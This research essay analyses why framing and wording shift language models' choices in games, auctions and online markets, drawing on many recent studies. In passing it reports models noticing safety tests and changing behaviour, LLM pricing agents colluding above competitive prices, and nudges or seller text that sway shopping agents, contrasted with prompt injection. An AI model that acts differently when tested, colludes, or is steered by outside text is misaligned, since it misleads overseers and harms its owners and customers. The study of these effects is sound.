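GPT-5.2 ranked its options less truthfully as a job seeker than as a student, but we can't tell why from that result alone. A score like the one from Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues doesn't identify the reason either, because it measures only how far a model's choices shift between two stories.

Wording may change a model's choices in at least five ways. It may call up a script, a way of playing that the model learned from its training text. It may change what the model expects the other player to do, or what the model is trying to achieve. The model may fail to work out what the rules imply and fall back on whatever the text makes prominent. Or it may react to the form of the text, such as a letter or a decimal point. Changes in expectations and aims are also the main explanations for framing effects in people. Several causes can act on the same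 choice, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

### The plans behind the bids

The largest body of evidence on recalled scripts comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had models write a short plan before every auction decision. They collected 21,990 plans: 14,073 from sealed second-price auctions, 510 from clock auctions, and 7,407 from GPT-4o's first-price and third-price auctions. A program searched each plan for eighteen features, such as a correct statement of the payment rule, speculation about rivals, or a worry about overpaying, and used them to assign the plan to one main strategy.

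In the second-price auctions, the most common strategy was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. For an item worth $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. Bidding below value makes sense in a first-price auction, but not in a second-price one, where a lower bid doesn't reduce the price the winner pays.

GPT-4o proposed bidding below its value in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions. Bidding below value is correct only in the first-price auction, so the model seems to have used the same approach in all three. In a smaller sample, Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed it least often in the first-price auction, at 45%, and more often in the second-price and third-price auctions, at 64% and 86%, where it was a mistake.

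When a plan named a dollar amount, the model nearly always bid close to it. The correlation between planned and actual bids was 0.97 to 0.99, and the average gap ranged from 28 to 82 cents across the four models. Most errors were therefore already in the plan before the model produced the final number.

More than half of the total error came from plans in which the program found no intention to bid at, above or below value. These 4,541 plans make up about a third of the second-price plans, and their bids were off by an average of $5.51. Gemma wrote 2,613 of them, and in about three-quarters of those it described its approach as cautious or conservative. Bidding below value was the most common strategy, but it led to bids that were only $1.84 too low on average.

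Keyword scoring is crude, however. Zhu and colleagues illustrate bidding without a value-based rule with a plan in which Gemini bids half its value, but that is a value-based rule. The program also ignores negation. When GPT-5 wrote that bidding below value only raises the chance of losing, the program counted this as a plan to bid below value.

To check the labels, a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified 2,573 of the plans without seeing the bids or the program's labels. The two agreed on 64% of plans when Zhu and colleagues used a few broad categories. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here chance alone would produce about 20% agreement, which gives

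κ = (0.64 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.55.

With ten finer categories, the two judges' kappa was only 0.36. They often disagreed over whether a low bid was meant to keep a profit or to avoid overpaying, so the report on these plans merges those two categories. No human has checked the labels yet.

The plans can't show where a habit came from. People tend to overbid in second-price auctions, so the models were not simply copying typical human bidders. Claude Sonnet 5's plans contain better evidence of recall. In 145 of them, most written after it read the menu description, it derived the equilibrium of a different auction, usually the first-price one. Its bids in those cases were $8.81 too low on average. The models in Ong's label swap likewise recommended tit-for-tat by name and then opened with the wrong move.

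But recognising a game doesn't determine what a model does in it. In Robinson and Burden's stories, the models' choices varied just as much when the models remarked that they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma as when they didn't.

### Better bids without better explanations

The Payoff Tree text contained only information that bidders could have derived from the rules, yet it cut their average error by more than half. The natural explanation is that the models hadn't worked out the implications themselves. If so, we might expect their plans to show better understanding after they read the text.

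Payoff Tree improved the bids, but plans mentioned the second-price rule about as often with it (32.7%) as without it (33.0%). Payoff Safety also improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written under it repeated its central point, that your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay. Correct statements of the payment rule fell from 3.9% to 2.8%.

A third text had the opposite effect. It was an instruction to consider the worst result of each possible bid and find one whose worst result was acceptable. The share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error barely changed, from $3.24 to $3.07 (p = 0.81). Plans that discussed the worst case were no more accurate than those that didn't.

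This advice was unlikely to help much, because these models mostly bid too low. Every bid up to your value has the same worst result, which is that you gain nothing, so worst-case reasoning gives no reason to prefer bidding your value to bidding $1. It does rule out bids above your value. That fits the improvement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often overbids, but it doesn't explain why Gemma improved too.

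Because bids closely followed the amounts in the plans, Payoff Safety and Payoff Tree presumably changed those amounts too. They did not change the reasons the models gave. Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes in the measured statements of understanding could account for at most 35% of Payoff Safety's effect on bids and 15% of Payoff Tree's. Both limits depend on the assumptions of their statistical model.

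The models may have understood more than they wrote, since the prompt asked for plans of no more than 50 words and a model can use a fact without writing it down. The keyword search for Payoff Safety's central point was also so narrow that it matched only 3 of the 21,990 plans. The second judge used a broader definition and found an explanation of why truthful bidding is safe in 2.7% of the older models' plans and 45% of the stronger models' plans.

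The results were similar in the clock auction, where Claude 3.5 Haiku could bid well without stating the rule of staying until the price reached its value. On average, it left within 27 cents of its value when it stated the rule and within 43 cents when it didn't.

### What models leave out of their answers

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* gives more direct evidence that a model's statements can omit information that its internal computation contains. Three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played games with a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card or the odds that an opponent would choose a certain action. The researchers asked each model to estimate this fact, and also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates it from the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt. In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the model's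 own answer.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The comparison also concerns stated beliefs, so it doesn't measure how faithful a step-by-step explanation is. Still, it gives good reason not to treat any of the written reasoning discussed here as a full record of how a model reached its choice.

### Expectations about the other player

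The same experiment also gives evidence on whether frames work by changing a model's expectations. In games with two actions, the researchers compared each model's play with a simple program that always chose the best reply to the belief found by the probe. The program would have earned more in about 95% of games. The researchers also altered the model's internal numbers to suggest a different opponent. This moved choices in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A friendly story could therefore make a model expect cooperation without much changing what it does.

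In Snowdrift, greater trust in a friend should have made GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 cooperate less if they wanted points, but they cooperated far more.

Beliefs can still cause mistakes in games where they should make no difference. When Zhu and colleagues asked bidders to predict what their rivals would do, the share of plans that speculated about rivals rose from 28% to 43%, and bids became less accurate. Part of the rise may be the model repeating the prompt's vocabulary. But the text about common knowledge of rationality fits the same pattern. It improved bids, and speculation about rivals fell to 12% of plans, though that fall could be due to chance.

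Wording also affects what models choose when there is no other player's choice to predict. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven games and decision tasks, keeping the payoffs the same. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, using its choices under some of the wordings. They then compared the formula's predictions for a new wording with those of a formula fitted to that wording. Their score is 0 if the two formulas make the same predictions and 1 if the predictions are as different as possible.

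The score averaged 0.525 in the dictator game, as high as in any of the tasks. Only the dictator makes a choice in this game, so expectations about another player's move can't explain the result. In the experiments on people, by contrast, renaming the dictator game had little or no effect.

However, the score is a worst-case measure, so many small changes in predicted amounts can add up to a high value, and chance differences between the two formulas keep it above zero. A dictator can also choose among many amounts, which leaves more room for differences than a game with two actions. The dictator result is therefore good evidence that something other than beliefs matters, but not that wording matters more in the dictator game than in other games.

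### Aims that come with the story

A story can also suggest what the model should try to achieve. Cobben and colleagues looked for such aims in 12,255 reasoning traces (the texts that models write before they answer) from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2. A judge model recorded which of eight kinds of reasoning each trace contained. On a sample of 60 traces, its agreement with two human experts (kappa 0.74 and 0.72) was nearly as high as the experts' agreement with each other (0.79).

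Talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when the players missed the socially best outcome. When they reached it, concern for total welfare was 21 points more common, concern for the worst-off player 13 points, and concern for AI safety 10 points.

This fits the view that models cooperate when a story leads them to adopt a wider aim. But the four models differ greatly in how often they cooperate, so the pooled figures may mostly reflect those differences. A model could also choose first and then write reasons to match. The analysis would be more convincing if it compared traces from the same model with the same payoffs but different stories.

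Models may also cooperate because they recognise a safety test and act to pass it. Cobben and colleagues had a judge look for this in traces from ten models. On average, 0.34% of traces showed a model noticing the test and changing its behaviour, and no model exceeded 2%. These rates are far too low to explain the cooperation in the stories, unless models often recognise a test without mentioning it in their traces.

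Models also seem to have different aims when there is no story. In Affonso's ten-round games with neutral labels, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, when a player who wants only points has no reason to cooperate. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

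A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Each company's training probably gives its models a default aim. If so, a story would influence them most when the prompt doesn't specify an aim. But Affonso compared finished models, so we can't tell from his data whether training for helpfulness or some other part of the process is responsible.

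A change in a model's aim doesn't always fully explain a change in its choice. The risk-averse persona raised the share of plans that mentioned risk from 29% to 99%, and bids fell further below value. But risk aversion doesn't change the best bid, so the models must also have failed to work out that bidding their value was safe.

### Letters and numbers

Sometimes models respond to wording that has nothing to do with the game's story or strategy. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was called A, but usually a much lower one when it was called B, even if the model's internal belief clearly favoured that action. When the researchers permuted the labels, the models still favoured the letter A rather than the first option on the list.

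If an experimenter calls cooperation A in one story and B in the other, a model biased toward A would cooperate more in the first story even if the story had no influence. Writing the model's belief about its opponent into the prompt reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

Han and colleagues found that the scale of the payoffs also affects how much models cooperate. But when Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts without changing the story, cooperation changed by only about 2 points.

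### Reasoning and capability

The evidence is mixed on whether models that reason more show smaller framing effects, as they should if these effects came only from a failure to work out the rules. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction lowered the average score from 0.373 to 0.326, where a lower score means that wording matters less, but the results varied considerably by task.

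| Task | Change in score with reasoning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Two-action games with stated payoffs | −0.265 | −80% |
| Public goods game | −0.067 | −14% |
| Choice between lotteries | −0.048 | −63% |
| Trust game (sending money that the receiver may return) | −0.044 | −8% |
| Beauty contest (guessing a fraction of the average guess) | −0.010 | −5% |
| Dictator game | +0.012 | +2% |
| Ultimatum game | +0.093 | +21% |

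Without the two-action games, the average would have fallen by only about 0.01. In those games, a model can find a good answer by comparing the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, it also has to decide how much fairness matters, and Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify whatever ideas of fairness the wording brings up. Ong also found mixed results. When GPT-4o reasoned, it adapted to the swapped labels less often with one version of the prompt and more often with another.

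DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, scored 0.049 in the two-action games and was close to the best of the other models in its two other tasks. But wording affected the other models least in those three tasks. Dong and colleagues report no results for DeepSeek-R1 in the dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games, where framing effects were larger.

Outside games, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports tests of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on nine decisions governed by explicit rules. Adding an emotional story changed the outcomes by −1.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.3 to 6.5. The paper concludes that reasoning did not change the models' sensitivity to such stories. A story also has less room to influence a decision dictated by a rule than a choice in a social dilemma.

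Greater capability helps in second-price auctions. GPT-5 based 55% of its plans on a formal proof that truthful bidding is best, and GPT-5 mini 36%, compared with at most 1.2% for any of the four older models. Both bid exactly their value whenever they gave such a proof. Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned just as formally, but 145 of its derivations were for the wrong auction, which shows that a capable model can calculate carefully for a game it has misidentified.

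In social dilemmas, by contrast, Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the usual measures of a model's capability and how often it reached the socially best outcome. The 25 models Affonso tested were similar in how well they coordinated and how deeply they reasoned about opponents, but differed widely in how often they cooperated.

Reasoning and capability therefore seem to help most when the rules determine the right answer. When the answer depends on what the model values, a more capable model may just be better at pursuing the aim the story suggests. None of these results measures framing effects across several generations of models with the same prompts, which would be the most direct test.

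### Experiments that could separate the causes

Suppose a model cooperates in 30% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas between business rivals and in 70% of those between friends. To test whether different expectations explain the gap, an experimenter could ask what the model expects the other player to do in each story. The question should go to a separate copy of the model, because asking bidders to predict their rivals' behaviour made their bids worse. Stated beliefs can also differ from internal ones, so the experimenter should tell the model in both stories that, say, 60% of earlier players cooperated. If the gap stays at 40 points, different expectations are probably not the cause.

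Letting the model move second is a cleaner test, as it was with people. The prompt then includes the other player's move, so if the model's choices differ between the stories, the difference can't come from a guess about that move.

The closest existing data are Affonso's records of how models responded to the previous round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% after the other player had defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). But those games continued for several rounds, so a player still had to guess how the other would respond. Affonso also did not compare stories.

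Games with a dominant strategy also help, because no belief about the other players can justify a change in choice, but a belief can still cause a mistake. In a second-price auction, the experimenter could rule that out by replacing the rival bidders with a random price drawn in advance, as Cason and Plott did with human subjects.

The table shows what each cause predicts for a second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma, along with one further test.

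| Cause | Gap between stories when the model moves second | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled script | Probably remains | Swap the payoffs of the two actions and see whether the choice follows the words or the payoffs |
| Expectation about the other player | Disappears | Give the same cooperation rate for earlier players in both stories |
| Changed aim | Remains | Use the same goal sentence in both stories |
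| Failure to work out the rules | Probably shrinks | Ask what each pair of actions pays, then add a sentence stating which action pays more |
| Letters or numbers | Remains if the form differs between stories | Keep the story and change only the letters, units or order |

Lorè and Heydari's prompts changed the story and the goal together, but it would be easy to test the two separately with four prompts. These would pair each story (business or friendship) with each goal (maximising points or preserving the relationship). If cooperation depended on the goal and hardly changed with the story, most of the gap between chief executives and friends would come from models following different instructions.

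## Writing rules for mechanisms in which language models take part

An experimenter who pairs two stories with two goals can find out whether the story or the goal changed a model's choice. Someone who runs an auction has the more practical problem of describing the rules, since the bidders will act on whatever description they read.

The standard theory of mechanism design considers only which outcome follows from each combination of actions, so it gives no reason to prefer one accurate description of the rules to another. Economists who design real markets know that participants need more than an accurate description. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, points out that participants will naturally try to work out whether to report their true preferences or to strategise, and that a mechanism that is simple to play makes it easier to see that reporting truthfully is in their interest.

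### The description as part of the design

Let θ be what the participants privately know, such as how much each of them values an item, and let g be the function from actions to outcomes. In the standard problem, participants choose actions b(θ), and the designer looks for a g such that g(b(θ)) is the intended outcome F(θ) for every θ. The intended outcome might be that the item goes to whoever values it most.

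If the participants are language models, their actions also depend on the description w, so we have to write b(θ, w). Let W be a set of accurate descriptions of g, and let the loss be how far the result falls short of the intended outcome. The designer's problem now has two versions:

- **Find the best wording.** Choose the w in W that makes the average loss as small as possible.
- **Make every wording work.** Choose g so that g(b(θ, w)) = F(θ) for every θ and every w in W.

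In the standard theory, b doesn't depend on w, so the two versions are the same. For language models, the first version suits a designer who writes the exact prompt every agent will read, while the second suits one who publishes rules that other people will translate, shorten or paraphrase. The second is much harder to meet, and it makes sense only for a stated class of wordings. A designer who can't meet it might instead minimize the largest average loss over W.

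Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, give a model of a single decision-maker that fits both versions. They write c(A, f) for the option that a person chooses from the set A under the frame f, which could be the order of a list, a default option or the amount of advertising. The options that the person chooses under at least one frame form the set

C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some f}.

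One of their examples is a person who takes the first good-enough option on a list. Suppose three job offers are worth 6, 8 and 9 to this person, and anything above 7 is good enough. The person takes whichever of the 8 and the 9 comes first, so C(A) contains both. Someone who controls the list can put the 9 first to make sure the person takes it, but someone who doesn't can be sure only that the person won't take the 6. Rules work under every wording if C(A) contains only the intended choice.

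Salant and Rubinstein also prove that any pattern of varying choices could have come from frames that the observer didn't see. An auctioneer who stores the bids but not the prompts may therefore never find out whether the wording caused a strange result.

Their model's definition of a frame excludes any information accompanying the options that is relevant to a sensible choice. So before a designer requires the same choice under every wording in W, someone has to check that the wordings don't differ in anything the participants ought to care about.

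The best wording also depends on which models take part. Shah and colleagues (2026) found that the clock wording reduced the average error of four models from 12.8% to 9.0% and also reduced the largest error. A designer who doesn't know which of the four will bid should therefore use it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash bid worse with that wording, so a designer who knows that every bidder will be that model should not use it.

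### What a bad wording costs

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at $40, $35 and $20. The total value is the winner's value for the item, since the payment only moves money from one person to another. The table shows the outcome of truthful bidding and of three kinds of mistake.

| Bids | Winner | Total value | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40, $35, $20 | First | $40 | $35 |
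| $34, $35, $20 | Second | $35 | $34 |
| $36, $31.50, $18 | First | $40 | $31.50 |
| $40, $35, $41 | Third | $20 | $40 |

In the second row, a wording leads the first bidder to offer $34 instead of $40. The second bidder wins and pays $34, so total value falls by $5 and revenue by $1. The first bidder loses the $5 profit it would have made, and the second gains $1.

A smaller mistake could have cost the first bidder nothing, since it would still have won at $35 with a bid of $36. The cost of a bidding error depends on whether the error changes the winner or the price, so its size is a poor guide to its cost.

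In the third row, every bidder offers 10% less than its value. The bidder who values the item most still wins, but the seller receives $3.50 less. If three bidders in the second-price auctions of Zhu and colleagues all bid exactly 88% of their value (GPT-4o's average), the item would always go to the bidder who values it most, and the seller would receive about $2.90 less per auction. A wording that affects some models more than others is worse for total value, because it can change the order of the bids and give the item to a bidder who values it less.

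In the last row, the third bidder wins an item worth $20 to it and pays $40, which halves the total value but earns the seller $5 more than truthful bidding would. A seller whose pay depends on revenue would therefore have a reason to keep wording that makes some agents overbid. Better knowledge of how models respond to descriptions would help that seller as much as it would help an honest one.

### Contracts that exist only in the prompt

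Cobben and colleagues tested five arrangements meant to help players reach good outcomes. They added a short paragraph describing an arrangement to each of their 1,535 stories and ran the results on six models. In three of the arrangements, the other player sends a message about what it intends to do, signs a contract that binds it, or offers to pay for cooperation. In the other two, a mediator recommends an action, or both players sign an agreement with penalties for breaking it. The researchers wrote the paragraph for each arrangement in four styles, making 20 versions.

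Without such a paragraph, the models reached the outcome with the largest total payoff in 62% of games. All five arrangements raised that share on average, but contracts added only 3 percentage points, while the mediator added 31.

The mediator's success is surprising because the paragraph does not change the payoffs. In one version, a respected expert privately recommends the cooperative action and says it "best balances organizational interests with systemic stability". A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to follow that recommendation.

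In game theory, a mediator can make recommendations that players have no reason to disobey. In Chicken, for example, it could toss a coin to decide which player to tell to swerve and which to tell to go straight. Cobben and colleagues' mediator instead recommends that both players swerve, so a player who trusts the other to obey would gain by going straight. The 31 points therefore probably measure how readily these models take advice from a prompt, and are little evidence of how a real mediator would perform.

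In Chicken, contracts raised the share of games that ended in a crash, with both players going straight, from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Each player had read a promise that the other would swerve. With the Snowdrift payoffs used earlier, a player who believes this promise earns 10 by going straight and only 5 by swerving. If both players believe it and choose the higher payoff, they both go straight and crash.

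An enforced contract would have prevented the crashes, because a player who has to swerve can't crash. In the experiment, the other player was described as bound by a contract, but the software didn't enforce it. The description was therefore false, so a requirement that every *accurate* wording should work would not have covered it. A designer who announces a commitment has to enforce it, or agents that reason well from the announcement will do worse than agents that ignore it.

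The four styles differ in substance as well as tone, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tone. One version of the message adds that the sender has a strong record of keeping its word, which is evidence about the other player and would be a good reason to hunt the stag in a Stag Hunt. One version of the payment offer promises that the payment makes cooperation "more profitable for you than any alternative". The formal version mentions only a conditional incentive, so the player has to guess how large the payment is. A test of tone would need to keep the promise, its source and the amount of money the same in all four styles.

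The average effect of the five arrangements also varied by model, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2. Someone who tested only GPT-5 Mini might have concluded that such paragraphs hardly matter.

### Who writes what the agent reads

A designer controls only part of the text an agent reads. The agent's owner writes its instructions, and competitors can add text through product pages, offers and messages.

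*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* reports experiments in which pricing agents set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Harmless-looking phrases in the owner's prompt affected how far above that level the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such outcomes autonomous algorithmic collusion, which algorithms produce "without explicit human design to collude".

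A true sentence could have this effect. Suppose two shops pay $6 for each item they sell, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $10, each shop earns $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 earns $300 on the first day. If the rival responds and both end up at $7, each earns $50 a day from then on.

The sentences "A lower price wins customers" and "A price war reduces later profits" are both true in this market. An owner who gives the agent only the second sentence hasn't lied to it or asked it to collude, but customers may pay $3 more. The authority that runs the market can't expect owners to remove such sentences, because owners profit from them.

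Competitors can influence an agent with nudges, commonly by preselecting an option. A nudge changes how options appear in a way that predictably shifts choices, without removing options or significantly altering incentives. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) contrasts nudges with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in content the agent processes. Nudges are a normal part of websites, so an agent encounters them during ordinary work, and a filter that looks for hostile instructions is not designed to stop them.

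In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people on a task in which a player chooses between baskets of prizes. The prizes' values are hidden, but the player can spend points to reveal them before choosing. In one version, the player could accept a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default every time.

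Accepting the default was often sensible, because Cherep and colleagues had picked it with a simple rule that tends to find good baskets. When the default was offered, people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179. Earnings alone would therefore not have revealed a problem with a model that accepts every default.

In another version, the player received a suggestion to take a randomly chosen basket. People followed it 35% of the time when it came before they chose and 25% of the time when it came after. Eight of the models followed early suggestions significantly more often than people did. People's earnings stayed at 171 points with early suggestions and rose to 174 with late ones, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

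These results are weaker evidence about pure rewording than they might seem, because the suggestion came with a free look at one of the basket's high-value prizes and so contained real information. A third nudge, which Cherep and colleagues call highlighting, changed the payoffs by deducting 1 point for revealing values in one row, instead of the 3 points deducted for other rows. The models still responded more strongly than people who faced the same choices, which is the relevant comparison for anyone who plans to replace a human buyer with an agent.

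### A real market that adapts to agents

The auction and matching experiments with language models all used simulated markets. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, instead examined more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They looked for mecha-nudges, changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A person who can see the reviews would learn little from the phrase, but a shopping agent might give it weight.

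They measure, in bits, how much a product's listing helps a particular model predict whether an agent would select the product. Suppose a model that hasn't seen the listing gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 80% after reading the listing, its remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits, so the listing contains 0.68 bits of usable information.

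Frey and Ethayarajh found that this quantity rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A test with human readers showed little or no change in the information people could use. If that is right, an owner who checks a page by eye may not notice the words that swayed the agent.

The study measured the sellers' texts and did not observe agents making purchases. GPT-5-mini stood in for the shopping agent, and a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to predict its decisions from the listings. A rise in usable information means that those decisions became easier to predict from the text, which can happen even if the agent doesn't select more products. Frey and Ethayarajh checked that AI-assisted writing does not explain the rise, but data of this kind can't show why the listings changed. Sellers may have optimised them for agents, copied successful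 competitors or given more information about the product. The evidence is good that text in a real market now suits models better than it used to, but it doesn't show how much spending has shifted as a result.

### Remedies and their limits

**Explaining why honesty is safe** is the easiest way to reduce misreporting in a strategy-proof mechanism. Across the four older models that Zhu and colleagues tested, bids averaged $2.67 below value under the usual rules, $1.13 below with the Payoff Tree text and about $0.50 below in a clock auction. The few sentences of added text thus reduced underbidding by roughly 70% as much as the clock auction did.

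The explanation has to be true of the actual mechanism. If a seller changes the rule so that winners pay their own bids but keeps the sentence "your bid determines if you win, not what you pay", bidders who value the item at $40 and trust the sentence will bid $40 and make no profit if they win. Agents that learn to rely on such sentences also become easier to cheat.

**Neutral labels.** Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with X and Y removes their connotations, and it helped the models in Ong's study follow the payoffs. But models can prefer the letter A to the letter B, so the designer should also assign letters at random. This keeps the preference from favouring either option on average, though it doesn't make any single choice more accurate. Removing the story as well as the labels is a much bigger change. It ended joint cooperation by Claude 4.5 Opus in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so designers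 can't treat a bare payoff table as the neutral version of a story.

Switching to a clock auction improves bids but takes more calls to the model. With steps of 50 cents, a bidder who values the item at $24.50 has to answer about 49 questions. Deferred acceptance usually has no obviously strategy-proof version.

A test on one wording or one model can mislead, since at least eight of the twenty auction texts that Zhu and colleagues tried made some of the four models more accurate and others less. But thorough testing takes many runs. If a wording produces no bad bids in n independent runs, the rate of bad bids could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, a designer would need about 300 runs without a bad bid for each combination of wording and model, or about 24,000 runs for ten wordings and eight models.

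Results also go out of date when providers withdraw the tested models. By the time Cobben and colleagues wanted to repeat their measurements, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were no longer available. Tests that pair a model only with itself also miss some failures. When Cobben and colleagues paired the answers of different models, the share of games with the best total payoff was 6 percentage points lower on average than in self-play, and 13 points lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

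A designer cannot test everything that owners and competitors will write. A right to cancel might protect against competitors' wording better than improvements to the designer's own wording would. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, argue that a sales frame probably has only a temporary effect on human buyers, who encounter it only at the point of sale. The effect has no time to fade when an agent completes a purchase in one session, but the agent's owner never saw the frame and could return the product. A right to cancel works for shops but not for auctions or school matches, where one participant's withdrawal changes the result for everyone else.

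The designer could publish the rules as a formal specification, either a payoff table or a short program, and agents could pass it to a solver, software that computes the best action. The solver's answer would not depend on any story told about the game. But if an agent had to write the specification from a text, the text's wording could still cause mistakes. Cobben and colleagues tested whether models could name the type of game and find its equilibrium.

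| Model | Naming the game | Finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 87% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 16% |

A solver would correct errors in the second column but not those in the first. Even if writing out the payoffs were no harder than naming the game, GPT-4o would still give the solver the wrong game in about a quarter of cases. The designer should therefore supply the specification.

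A second-price auction doesn't need a solver, because the owner can have the model estimate what the item is worth and have a simple program bid that amount. This would prevent the model from bidding below its estimate, but a seller's description could still influence the estimate.

Solvers are less attractive in social dilemmas. Given the payoffs of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a solver always returns defection. It does not account for anything missing from the payoffs, such as the defence minister's worry about accidental escalation.

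### Will stronger models make wording matter less?

There is good evidence that they already do in some tasks. The stronger models that Zhu and colleagues tested bid almost exactly their value under the usual rules. In Cherep and colleagues' experiments, o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults and suggestions. A designer might reasonably decide to wait for better models rather than spend months perfecting the wording of the rules.

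One problem with waiting is that a strong model can still fail badly on a wording its developers may never have tried, as Claude Sonnet 5's bids under the menu description showed. Another is that matching people is a modest standard, since the default raised people's choice of the same basket by 37 percentage points.

The third problem is the cost of reasoning. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at its minimum reasoning level, and less often as it reasoned more. But the low level cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum, and the medium level more than 100 times as much. An owner whose agent makes thousands of small purchases a day may well choose the cheap setting. The designer usually can't see which setting an agent uses, so they have to write rules for the weakest agents likely to take part.

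More reasoning does not always solve the problem either. When Cherep and colleagues made the less useful row of values cheaper to reveal, GPT-5 started with that row less often as it reasoned more, but Gemini 2.5 Pro started with it more often.

### Context that an agent should respond to

Making agents completely indifferent to wording could do harm, because some differences that look like mere wording are relevant. For example, an agent that treats a signed contract like any other line in a payoff table would be a poor choice to represent a business that values its reputation.

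The source of the context matters. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) sets the standard that an agent should follow its user's intentions "without being easily swayed by outside influence". An agent should take into account its user's statement that a business partner is a friend, but probably not a claim on the partner's own sales page that the deal is between friends.

An agent may also give a friendly context more or less weight than its owner would. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate of joint cooperation in Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemmas when it played against itself. Paired with the other 14 models, it reached joint cooperation 44 percentage points less often. Because it cooperated almost every time, it usually got the worst payoff when joint cooperation failed. Some owners would accept that, but others would want to know before delegating a negotiation.

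A designer can avoid part of this conflict by writing rules under which cooperating scores higher than defecting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2, an enforced fine of 6 points for defection makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Cooperating then earns 5 points instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of −3 against a defector. An agent that tries only to maximize its points therefore has the same reason to cooperate whether the prompt calls the arrangement a contract, a friendship or option B.
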